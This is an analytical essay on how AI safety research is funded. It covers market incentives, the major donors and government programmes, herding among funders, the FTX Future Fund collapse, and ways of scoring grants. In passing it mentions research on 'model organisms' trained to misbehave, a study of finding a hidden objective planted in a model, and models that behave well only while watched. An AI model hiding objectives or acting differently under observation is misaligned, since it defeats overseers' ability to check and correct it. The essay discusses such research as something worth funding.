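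Companies also neglect patients who can't pay. *Drug development for neglected diseases* (Trouiller et al., 2002) found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs marketed between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis.

Cancer prevention is an easier case for private funders than much of AI safety, because a company could eventually sell a successful drug. If private funders avoid research that takes a long time to make money, they have even less reason to fund research that never will. Medicine also has a clear measure of success in years of life. Alignment theory has no equivalent, so nobody can calculate the harm from neglecting it.

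#### Safety's share of AI research

The available figures for AI are much cruder. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022. They made up about 2% of all AI research, although the number published each year roughly quadrupled over the period.

This share is small, but nobody knows what the right share would be. One good paper on safety could be worth more than a hundred on advertising. The count also doesn't show who paid for the articles, leaves out unpublished work inside companies, and ends before the current generation of AI models.

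In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and considered which topics the companies had a commercial reason to study. They identified three topics with few or no papers and little prospect that companies would gain stronger incentives to study them: the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, designs that would make AI safe from the start, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault.

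The forecast was partly wrong. Anthropic has since published several studies of model organisms, including one in 2025 in which teams of researchers had to find a hidden objective that their colleagues had trained into a model. So developers sometimes fund work that seems to have no buyer, and a public funder should check what they are doing before it assumes a topic is neglected.

### Don't customers want safe AI?

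AI developers have commercial reasons to make their products reliable. A bank won't buy an agent that sends money to the wrong account, and a hospital won't buy one that leaks patients' records. Developers therefore spend their own money preventing such failures, and a government that paid for the same work would often be replacing private money.

Customers pay only to avoid harm that would fall on them, however, and only if they can tell a safer product from a riskier one. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer £20 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost customers £500 million and everyone else £50 billion. The measure is worth £505 million to society, but customers should be willing to pay only up to £5 million for it, so the developer would lose at least £15 million if it relied on them to cover the cost.

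Courts could narrow this gap by making the developer pay for the damage. But a developer worth £10 billion can't pay out £50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to spend at most about £100 million on prevention. That would be enough to justify this measure but not one that cost £200 million. The threat is weaker still if nobody can trace the harm to a particular company's model.

The market therefore covers some risks far better than others. It works best when an AI agent damages its user's own business in an obvious way, and poorly when a criminal uses a model to attack strangers or when many companies' systems cause a problem together. Customers also can't reward a developer for preventing a failure they can't test for, such as a model that behaves well only while people are checking it.

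Competition also discourages developers from funding safety research, because research that helps one developer often helps its rivals too. Suppose a study would cost £10 million and save each of ten developers £3 million. It would save them £30 million in total, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each would rather another company paid.

Developers have funded a good deal of safety research for reasons other than serving their customers. Some of their founders and employees worry about the same risks as the public, and others want to avoid strict regulation. But a company can stop acting on these motives when money is short, so a government would be taking a risk if it relied on them for work it considered essential.

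### Can a donation count as a match?

Unlike an ordinary investor, a foundation can pay for *σ* directly. In the zero-return example, the project has a *p* of 2% and a *σ* of 100, so its expected benefit is 2. A foundation asked to pay half the cost would agree if it cared about at least a quarter of that benefit, even if it added no expertise. A matching requirement that accepts donations can therefore reach projects that no private investor would fund.

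Whether donations count as matching funds depends on the programme. A company applying for the US Air Force's TACFI awards might be able to count a foundation grant, but a research charity could not apply. The EU's STEP Scale Up scheme requires a commitment from a qualified investor, which a donation would not provide. Britain's grants for open, non-commercial work can cover the full cost, so these projects may not need matching funds.

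Donations and investments also provide different evidence about a project. A foundation that funds alignment research has presumably judged that the research would benefit the public, which is what the government wants to know. But the foundation doesn't have to find out whether anyone would buy the result, and it may keep funding a weak project for years without losing money it expected to get back.

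The donor may also have taken the money from another safety project. If a foundation has £10 million a year for AI safety and moves £1 million of it to meet a government's matching requirement, the government has added its own £1 million but attracted no new private money. It has also shifted the foundation's support, perhaps towards projects that officials find easiest to approve.

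## Who pays for AI safety research, and do those funders follow one another?

A small group of donors pays for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. A government that accepts their grants as matching funds, or treats them as evidence that a project is good, relies on those donors much as a technology fund relies on venture investors.

### Where the money comes from

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and in September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year.

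The table's estimates for the larger donors come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a website where researchers raise money through public proposals. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes grants for work on other catastrophic risks.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
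| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mostly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
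| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

With four smaller funders included, the estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to 54%. Both totals count some money twice because some funders give through others.

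The money is also less dispersed than the list makes it look. Moskovitz pays for most of Coefficient's grants. He also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the other $34 million. For the first round of Lightcone Commons, Tallinn promised $10 million and Moskovitz promised about $5 million.

Governments spend much less on outside research. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, runs the £27 million Alignment Project. It has also awarded about £4 million to 20 projects on how AI affects systems such as healthcare and energy (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects*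 include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should. These British programmes total about $120 million over several years, roughly an eighth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

Other governments' programmes are of similar size or smaller. In 2024, Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. In 2025, the European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing general-purpose AI, which is closer to buying a service than funding research. In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. The foundation is now working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such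 as interpretability and control.

#### What companies spend

AI companies often give computing power instead of cash. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised British safety researchers computing "valued at $250 million" over five years. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. Such gifts probably cost the company less than their list price, and they are more useful to projects that need a lot of computing than to a mathematician who needs a salary. The developers' main joint fund, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, started with just over $10 million in 2023. It has announced no new grants since December 2025 and appears to be closing, according to Manifund.

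The largest unknown is how much AI developers spend on safety research in-house. They don't publish comparable budgets, and it is hard to decide what counts as safety research, because research that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. A developer with 200 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, including computing, would spend $200 million a year, as much as Longview expects to direct in 2026.

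Public promises are a poor guide to this spending. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the clearest case of governments, donors and AI companies paying for the same research. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in 2025, and the first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries in February 2026 (British government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The awards totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions, so about 7% succeeded (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research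 Teams*). The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and computer science.

| Type of partner | Partners |
|---|---|
| Governments and research bodies | UK AI Security Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Australia's AI Safety Institute, Canada's AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) |
| Philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy |
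| Venture investors | Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services |

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other companies' contributions are not public. The institute oversees the selection, and OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

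The project has a seven-member advisory board of outside experts, some of whom have ties to funders or applicants. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired OpenAI's safety committee. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. The government did not explain in its announcement how it handles such ties, which are common in a small field. Board members may well have stayed out of decisions that affected them.

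At least some of the money seems to depend on a partner's interests. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers were among the winners and that its own two were funded by CIFAR's Canadian AI safety programme. Canada may have paid for the Canadian projects only after they were chosen. But if a partner pays only for researchers from its own country, a Canadian project could beat a slightly stronger one from a country without a partner.

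The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* offers researchers a chance of venture investment from private funders "to accelerate commercial alignment solutions". Only researchers whose work could lead to a product can use this extra money.

#### What companies gain and what independence costs

OpenAI gets more from the Alignment Project than its £5.6 million would buy alone, because it can use the published results of all £27 million of research. It also meets promising researchers it might hire and gets some public credit. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the project "complements our internal alignment work". The public benefits too, because OpenAI's competitors can use the research it has paid for.

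A company's influence could be hard to see. An official might hesitate over a study that could embarrass OpenAI without being told to, especially if the project hopes for another donation. The institute also tests the models of companies that support its grants, which puts it in an awkward position.

If the institute had refused the companies' money, it would have lost OpenAI's £5.6 million, enough to fund about 12 projects of average size. It might also have lost cloud computing credits, which were worth up to £5 million when the project launched, according to DIGIT.

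Some donors give up money to stay independent. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but it has promised the shares to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This keeps Coefficient from profiting when its policy grants help those companies. It expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, and none of the proceeds will fund safety research.

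Government funding is also uncertain. In February 2026 ministers said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August the institute was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Do donors copy one another?

Unlike venture investors, donors have a reason to avoid projects that other donors might fund. An early investor in a good company gets more shares for its money, so investors want to be first. But a donor who cares only about the result would rather someone else paid. Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors share costs, says, "In nonprofit funding, everyone wants to be last". If two donors want the same project to happen and each waits for the other, it may never start.

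Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by splitting the cost of a project among the donors who want it, in proportion to how much each gives in that round. If one donor gives $10 million and another $5 million, and both want a $300,000 project, the first pays $200,000 and the second pays $100,000.

Donors who want to give last are less likely to crowd into the same projects, but they can still copy each other's refusals. Suppose that half of all projects are good and that Coefficient judges 70% of them correctly. A project it has refused then has only a 30% chance of being good, so a smaller donor might sensibly stay away. But Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, and it may never have looked at a project it hasn't funded. If it examines only 40% of projects, one without a Coefficient grant still has a 45% chance of being good. A donor who treats every missing grant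 as a refusal would put that chance at 30%, which is much too low.

Funders also rely on some of the same people. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons. The manager of Schmidt's AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. One adviser's mistake can therefore affect more than one funder's decisions, though this overlap doesn't prove that the funders copy each other.

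Coefficient's size matters more than any of these links. In July 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient is its only funder so far, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it. This could make herding inside Coefficient less likely, since two people can back an unusual idea without persuading a committee, but a large part of the field can also depend on two people's opinion of a project.

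#### Grants that require other donors

Some donors now set matching requirements of their own. Tallinn promised Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million in recommendations conditional on outside donations, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). One research group, PIBBSS, could receive $994,000 of its recommended $1,014,000 only if it found other donors.

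The fund wants its grantees to depend less on Tallinn. But the rule also favors projects that other donors already like, because the fund's software gave a higher rating to applicants who agreed to conditional money. The outside donations are also weak evidence of quality, because the donors know that Tallinn has already approved the project.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

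The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately tries to keep its evaluators' opinions separate. Its method has five steps:

1. A researcher applies for a quick "speculation grant". About 40 people each have a budget of $400,000–500,000 for these, and approval from any one of them guarantees the application a full evaluation.
2. Evaluators, of whom there were 12 in 2025, estimate how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant. The first $100,000 might keep a project alive, while the fifth might achieve very little.
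3. They discuss the applications and can change their estimates.
4. The donor decides how much to rely on each evaluator.
5. Software uses all these numbers to simulate ways of dividing the money, and the donor makes the final adjustments.

This gives a minority opinion more influence than an ordinary vote would. Suppose three evaluators give a project 10, 1 and 1 out of 10, and a committee funds projects that average at least 5. The project averages 4, so the committee rejects it. If each evaluator controls a third of the money instead, the enthusiastic one can fund the project alone. The fund also allocates some of its money, about $3.6 million in 2025, according to the average opinion.

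The 2025 results suggest that the evaluators did differ. They worked in three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Only nine of the 88 recommendations included money from all three tracks, while 33 included money from just one. The Freedom evaluators recommended over $1 million for PIBBSS, and the Main evaluators recommended $12,000. For SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous DNA, the Freedom evaluators recommended $77,000 and the Main evaluators $1.4 million.

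Some of these differences may have causes other than disagreement. The tracks had different purposes, and an evaluator has less reason to fund a project that someone else is already funding. Conflicts of interest may also explain some of the differences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1.56 million from the Freedom track and only $46,000 from the Main track, but two of the six Main evaluators ran MIRI and may have had to stay out of the decision.

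The method also gives some evaluators more power than others, because the donor can choose whom to trust. The three people in the Freedom track directed 41% of the money in 2025, far more than the fund had expected. In 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor, that track directed almost half.

The 2026 round had more problems. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, admitted that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and that some projects the evaluators recommended had not gone forward. The company had also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 disputed grants. It later said it had been wrong to suggest that the panel had a veto. The company named four of the organisations, and the fund had recommended grants to three of them the year before: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Asking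 grantees to comment on other grants brings in expertise but also gives established organisations a say over possible rivals.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Even when funders make independent judgements, a field is not protected if its money comes from one source. The FTX Future Fund showed this in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose investors missed its fraud, had started the fund that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was one of its main causes, and it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, possibly up to $1 billion.

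By the end of June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to its own update. Its staff chose the 25 largest, and an open call for applications produced 69. "Regrantors", outsiders to whom the fund had given their own budgets, chose the other 168, worth about $31 million. Few funders have had so many people making separate decisions.

On November 10, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. By then the fund had committed about $160 million. Some researchers had hired staff or left jobs for grants that never arrived.

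Grantees who had already received FTX money might have to return it, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes recover a failed company's past payments for its creditors. Careful grantees therefore stopped spending it. The Alignment Research Center, which studies alignment theory, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers sought records about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay back about $26.8 million.

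Other donors filled part of the gap. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost money to apply to it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered its quick speculation grants. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, made emergency grants of up to about $10,000. But Open Philanthropy, the field's largest remaining donor, also paused most of its new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it worked out what to do. Falling technology shares had already reduced its funds, and many more people now wanted them. It is unclear how much of the lost money other donors eventually replaced.

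Under a matching requirement, a project that qualified in October with a promise of money from the Future Fund would have failed to qualify in November, even though the loss of FTX money was not evidence about the quality of its research.

#### Could AI shares cause the next shock?

Much of the new money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) linked $40 billion a year of future giving to two stock market listings. One of those listings, Anthropic's, has since taken place, on November 19, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. They can give it to any cause, so nobody knows how much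 will go to AI safety.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading developers lost 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. If so, most of the largest donors could lose money at the same time, however independently they choose their grants. One commenter replied that the money might matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI development would also slow. That is possible, but the companies could lose most of their value because of competition or regulation while their models kept improving.

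### Is it just a small field?

Donors may agree without copying one another, because few people can judge alignment research and those people know the same facts. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) provides some evidence for this, reporting that the field lacked both talent and a clear strategy when Coefficient started funding AI safety more than a decade ago. If so, consulting people outside that small group wouldn't give donors better advice.

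The same letter shows the danger of relying on a few judges. Many of Coefficient's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that grew into MATS, now a leading training programme for safety researchers. Coefficient was right that time, but nobody can count the projects that looked equally unpromising and never got a grant.

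Adding independent funders would reduce this risk. If each funder judges 70% of projects correctly, a single funder rejects 30% of good projects, while three independent funders would all reject only 2.7% of them. However, at least one of the three would fund 66% of bad projects, compared with 30% for a single funder. That is usually acceptable when a bad project only wastes money. It is much worse when a project could do harm, for example by making dangerous AI abilities easier to build, because one funder's mistake is then enough to cause it.

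These figures assume that the funders' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they share advisers and read the same papers. Like the ten investors in the earlier example, a dozen such funders may provide less information than two independent ones. A list of grants doesn't show whether funders agree because of shared knowledge, which makes them all more accurate, or because of a shared blind spot, which makes them wrong together.

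The defence should also weaken as the field grows. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were all long established in the field, so much of the increase came from funders who were already choosing what to support and now had more to spend. But the Alignment Project has brought in advisers from cryptography and psychology, and in September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million for a new safety fund.

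### Which research do people call neglected?

Funders often describe problems as neglected. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) offers founders between $200,000 and more than $200 million per new organisation to solve "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Astralis says that work in Asia, including China, gets too little money. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and two other funders offered up to $10 million for research on risks from many AI systems interacting, one of the topics that Delaney, Guest and Williams had found companies were avoiding. These are informed opinions, but a funder that calls its own priority neglected is also making a case for that priority.

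Researchers disagree about what AI safety research lacks. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that jobs and funding are "biased against research ambition", so researchers choose safer problems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research and advises the Alignment Project, replied that work on understanding the inner mechanisms of AI models, a popular and ambitious field, had probably been bad for AI safety research overall, because the people doing it could have done something more useful. He was glad, though, that the Alignment Research Center had attempted its ambitious theoretical work. A donor who relied on Shlegeris would make different grants from one who relied on Braun.

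Counts of projects are more systematic. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, sorted projects from four training programmes, including MATS, by theme. Such a count can show what senior researchers want newcomers to work on, but it leaves out most experienced researchers and doesn't show how much money each theme receives. A theme may have few projects because it is unpromising, too new, or too hard for beginners.

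A better test would look at good applications that failed for lack of money. The closest evidence is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of further funding opportunities from its 2025 round that its evaluators would support if other donors paid. But researchers who expect a refusal may never apply, and money may not be the main shortage. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work most, and that the field has more promising projects than people to do them.

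## How could a public funder use private information without copying it?

A government learns most from an investor's decision if its officials have already formed their own view of the company, because they can then ask why the two views differ. But better judgement of companies does little to reduce bubbles and neglect, which depend mainly on how the government sets its budgets and which projects its rules allow.

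### Avoiding correlated errors

#### Blind scoring

An agency can hide who else has invested in a company, and at what price, until its reviewers have submitted their scores. The reviewers then see this information and can revise their scores.

The best evidence comes from Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) describes an experiment that hid other people's forecasts from randomly chosen users, then revealed them and let the users revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average blind forecast was significantly more accurate than the average revised one for ten stocks and less accurate for two. Estimize then switched to blind forecasting. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the site's average forecast beat Wall Street's 64% of the time when users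 couldn't see each other's estimates and 57% when they could.

However, individual forecasts were more accurate when users could see what others thought. An official who never looked at investors' decisions would therefore make worse choices about individual companies. The agency can combine officials' blind scores with investors' decisions at the end. Suppose again that half of companies are good, the investor is right 70% of the time, and the officials' blind score is right 65% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows the chance that a company is good.

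| | Investor backs the company | Investor declines |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable blind score | 81% | 44% |
| Unfavourable blind score | 56% | 19% |

A matching requirement rules out every company in the right-hand column. But if a good company is worth £2 million to the country and a bad one loses £1 million, funding a company with a 44% chance of being good gains about £330,000 on average. Officials rarely hear about investors' refusals, so they would have to ask each company which investors it had approached.

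Blind scoring probably matters most for inexperienced staff. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014) sent nearly 17,000 emails about start-ups to 4,500 investors on the website AngelList, randomly varying the information in them. The average investor did not respond to news of who was leading the round, but the least experienced investors did.

Reviewers may already know who has invested, because companies like to announce famous backers. Israel's Start-up Fund partly avoids this problem by letting companies apply before they have an investor and then giving them a limited time to raise the rest of the money, according to the OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*. Officials who judge a company at that point have no investor to copy, although their decision may influence later investors.

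#### Reviewers with no stake

An agency can also pay technical experts to assess a company, provided they have no money in it, its rivals or the funds that are investing. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, studied over 18,500 scores from a large American accelerator. In the first stage, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or school scored the same start-up 8–11% higher than other judges did, and their scores predicted its later performance less well. A financial tie could easily bias scores more.

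The bias appeared mostly among judges working alone. When judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring, they asked more about the business and picked better companies. This is consistent with the Estimize result, because Estimize users saw only other people's numbers, while the judges heard founders answer other judges' questions. An agency can let its reviewers question a company together without telling them who its investors are.

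Independent reviewers cost money and can be hard to find in a small field, but an agency may not need many. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) cites a study of 280 grant applications in which adding more than four reviewers barely improved predictions of the funding board's decision.

#### Champions

Committees tend to reject projects that one member loves and the others dislike. Some funders therefore let a single reviewer approve a project with a vote often called a golden ticket. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a golden ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

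Some venture firms already let a single partner approve investments in very young companies. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 35 of the largest American firms and found that 60% allowed this at the seed stage, whatever the other partners thought, but only 20% did at the next stage. Firms may do this because, if a great company usually has one extraordinary strength and several ordinary features, as the paper's model assumes, most partners will see only the ordinary ones. In the paper's example of a fund with 25 investments, the chance that at least one returns ten times its cost is 55.7% if one partner can approve a deal and 20.2% if a majority must.

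Haining Wang found less encouraging evidence when he compared ways of choosing papers for extra places from 10,625 that a leading AI conference had rejected. Papers with the next-best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually keen reviewer. Papers with one keen reviewer did about as well as papers drawn at random.

Both findings may be right, because Wang measured average citations while Malenko and colleagues were interested in rare, enormous successes. Fitzgerald and Ray also found that a champion rule gave more variable results and might be better at finding outliers. But Wang inferred support from scores, and a reviewer with only one golden ticket might use it more carefully.

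For a government, the greater danger is favouritism. Malenko and colleagues found that the champion rule stops working when committee members push pet projects. A government could limit the damage by giving each reviewer one vote a year, publishing the reviewer's name and reasons, and applying the rule to only a small part of the budget. It should not use the rule for research that could do serious harm.

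#### Lotteries among close applications

Reviewers often can't tell whether the last application they fund is better than the first one they reject. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) explains that the statistical evidence for a difference between neighbouring scores is often weak. Haining Wang cites an Australian study in which 59% of funded grants would sometimes have been rejected if different reviewers had scored them. Officials breaking such ties may be tempted to favour the applicant with the most famous backers. A partial lottery removes that temptation by choosing among the close cases at random.

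The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tried this in 2017. The foundation reports that it received 594 applications and shortlisted 119, of which its jury approved 17 directly and 85 went into a draw. Knoke reports that researchers who monitored the experiment found that it made the grantees more diverse.

The British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery for small research grants since 2022 and has extended the trial to 2028. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Their share of applications rose by the same amount, so the change may come mostly from who applied. Total applications also rose by about 70%, so if the number of awards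 stayed the same, each applicant's chance of getting one fell by about 40%.

About 60% of the British Academy's applicants pass its quality threshold and enter its funding lottery, so an outstanding proposal has the same chance of funding as one that barely passed. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticises this kind of lottery because a clearly weaker proposal can beat a stronger one. Funding the best applications without a draw, as the Volkswagen Foundation did, reduces the problem.

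Lotteries let a funder measure additionality, since chance alone separates the winners from the losers, though nobody has shown that they lead to better research. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used a New Zealand health lottery this way and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winning had no clear effect on publications or citations, but the sample was too small to settle the matter. The results were compatible with anything from a third fewer publications to 39% more.

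Lotteries suit grants better than share purchases because a funding round may close before the draw. They also make later investors less likely to count the same information twice, since those investors know that chance decided which of the similarly rated applicants won.

#### Recording reasons

Researchers also need both the blind scores and the final decisions to detect herding, and auditors can learn more if officials record their reasons for any change between the two. With the accuracies in the blind-scoring example, officials and investors who judged every company independently would agree 56% of the time. If the final decisions matched investors' choices 90% of the time but the blind scores matched only 56%, officials would be giving up most of their own information.

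Records take staff time, and officials who fear blame may write them to protect themselves. Auditors can reduce this fear by asking whether a decision was reasonable when the official made it, instead of criticising every loss. Otherwise officials will go back to copying well-known investors.

### Avoiding bubbles

Josh Lerner, the economist who studied start-up prices with Gompers, advised governments in *When Bureaucrats Meet Entrepreneurs* (2002) to look for technologies that venture investors currently find unfashionable. He also advised them to give more money to venture-backed companies when the supply of venture capital is falling. Both policies would move public money away from where it is most likely to raise prices.

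The US–China trade war provides some evidence on downturns. In *Coming to the Rescue*, Chen, Gong and Li compared Chinese manufacturing industries with high and low exposure to American tariffs. In the exposed industries, the chance that a private fund invested in a given quarter fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about 80% of the average chance. For funds with at least 20% government money, the fall was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Those funds were also more likely to support companies with more patent applications. So state funds can keep investing when private funds cut back, although the state funds in this study may have been following national industrial policy instead of judging which companies deserved help.

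Investors may be avoiding a technology because it doesn't work. In *Evaluating the Small Business Innovation Research Program*, Lerner and Kegler warn about public money going to companies that professional investors have rejected. Officials should therefore find out why investors are staying away. Public support is easier to justify when investors are put off by a long wait for revenue than when they are put off by a failed prototype.

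Downturns also close companies that should never have raised money. In *Boom and Bust in the Venture Capital Industry*, Lerner thought that many dire predictions about the collapse after the internet boom were overstated. Blind scores made before a downturn could help officials decide which companies to rescue, because they would not reflect the panic.

Israel has followed both parts of Lerner's advice. In September 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority (2025) announced about $70 million in grants for deep-tech venture funds that have trouble raising money. By January 2026 it had invested about $450 million in Israeli venture funds during a long global slowdown, according to its *Yozma Fund Deploys USD 450M to Strengthen Israeli Venture Capital Funds* (2026). It is too early to judge the results.

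#### Match rates that fall in a boom

A government can write the same idea into its matching rule. Suppose private investors put 200 into a sector in a normal year and the government adds half as much, or 100. If private investment doubles to 400, halving the match rate to 25% only keeps public spending at 100. To reduce public spending in a boom, the rate has to fall faster than private investment rises. One formula that does this is:

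match rate = 50% × (normal private investment ÷ current private investment)²

If private investment were 400, the rate would be 12.5% and the government would spend 50. If private investment fell to 100, the rate would be 200% and the government would spend 200. If the normal level were set as a five-year average, officials would not have to decide whether they were in a boom.

The formula has two drawbacks. It would reduce support for a technology that had become popular because it had started to work. In a slump, investors would pay only a third of the total, so their decisions would be weaker evidence of quality. A government would probably want to cap the rate.

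#### Caps on valuation

A public fund can refuse to buy shares above a set price, such as twice the ten-year average for companies at the same stage. This addresses the danger of matching private terms. With a limit of $200 million for a Series A, for example, Britain's Sovereign AI Fund could not have joined Agon's round at $450 million. Nobody knows yet whether staying out would have been a good decision.

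A cap would exclude some of the best companies as well as the overpriced ones, and founders could get around it by accepting a lower headline price if investors gave up other rights in exchange. A fund with a cap would therefore still need staff who can value a whole deal. The fund could offer companies above the cap a contract or computing time instead of buying shares.

### Extra gains or protection from losses?

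A government that wants investors to join can let them keep more of the profit or cover some of their losses. Israel's Yozma programme is the best-known example of offering more profit. The government started it in 1993 with $100 million and invested in ten private venture funds of about $20 million each. Every fund had to include a foreign venture firm and an Israeli financial institution. The state took 40% of each fund, and the other partners could buy out its share after five years, which they did in most cases. By 2000, almost all venture investment in Israel was private, according to the OECD.

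Protecting investors from losses has a worse record. Germany's WFG, founded in 1975, covered up to 75% of its investors' losses and let entrepreneurs cheaply buy back the shares it held in their companies. It lost about 25% a year. In Israel, an earlier guarantee programme, Inbal, failed to produce lasting venture funds, according to the Global Entrepreneurship Network.

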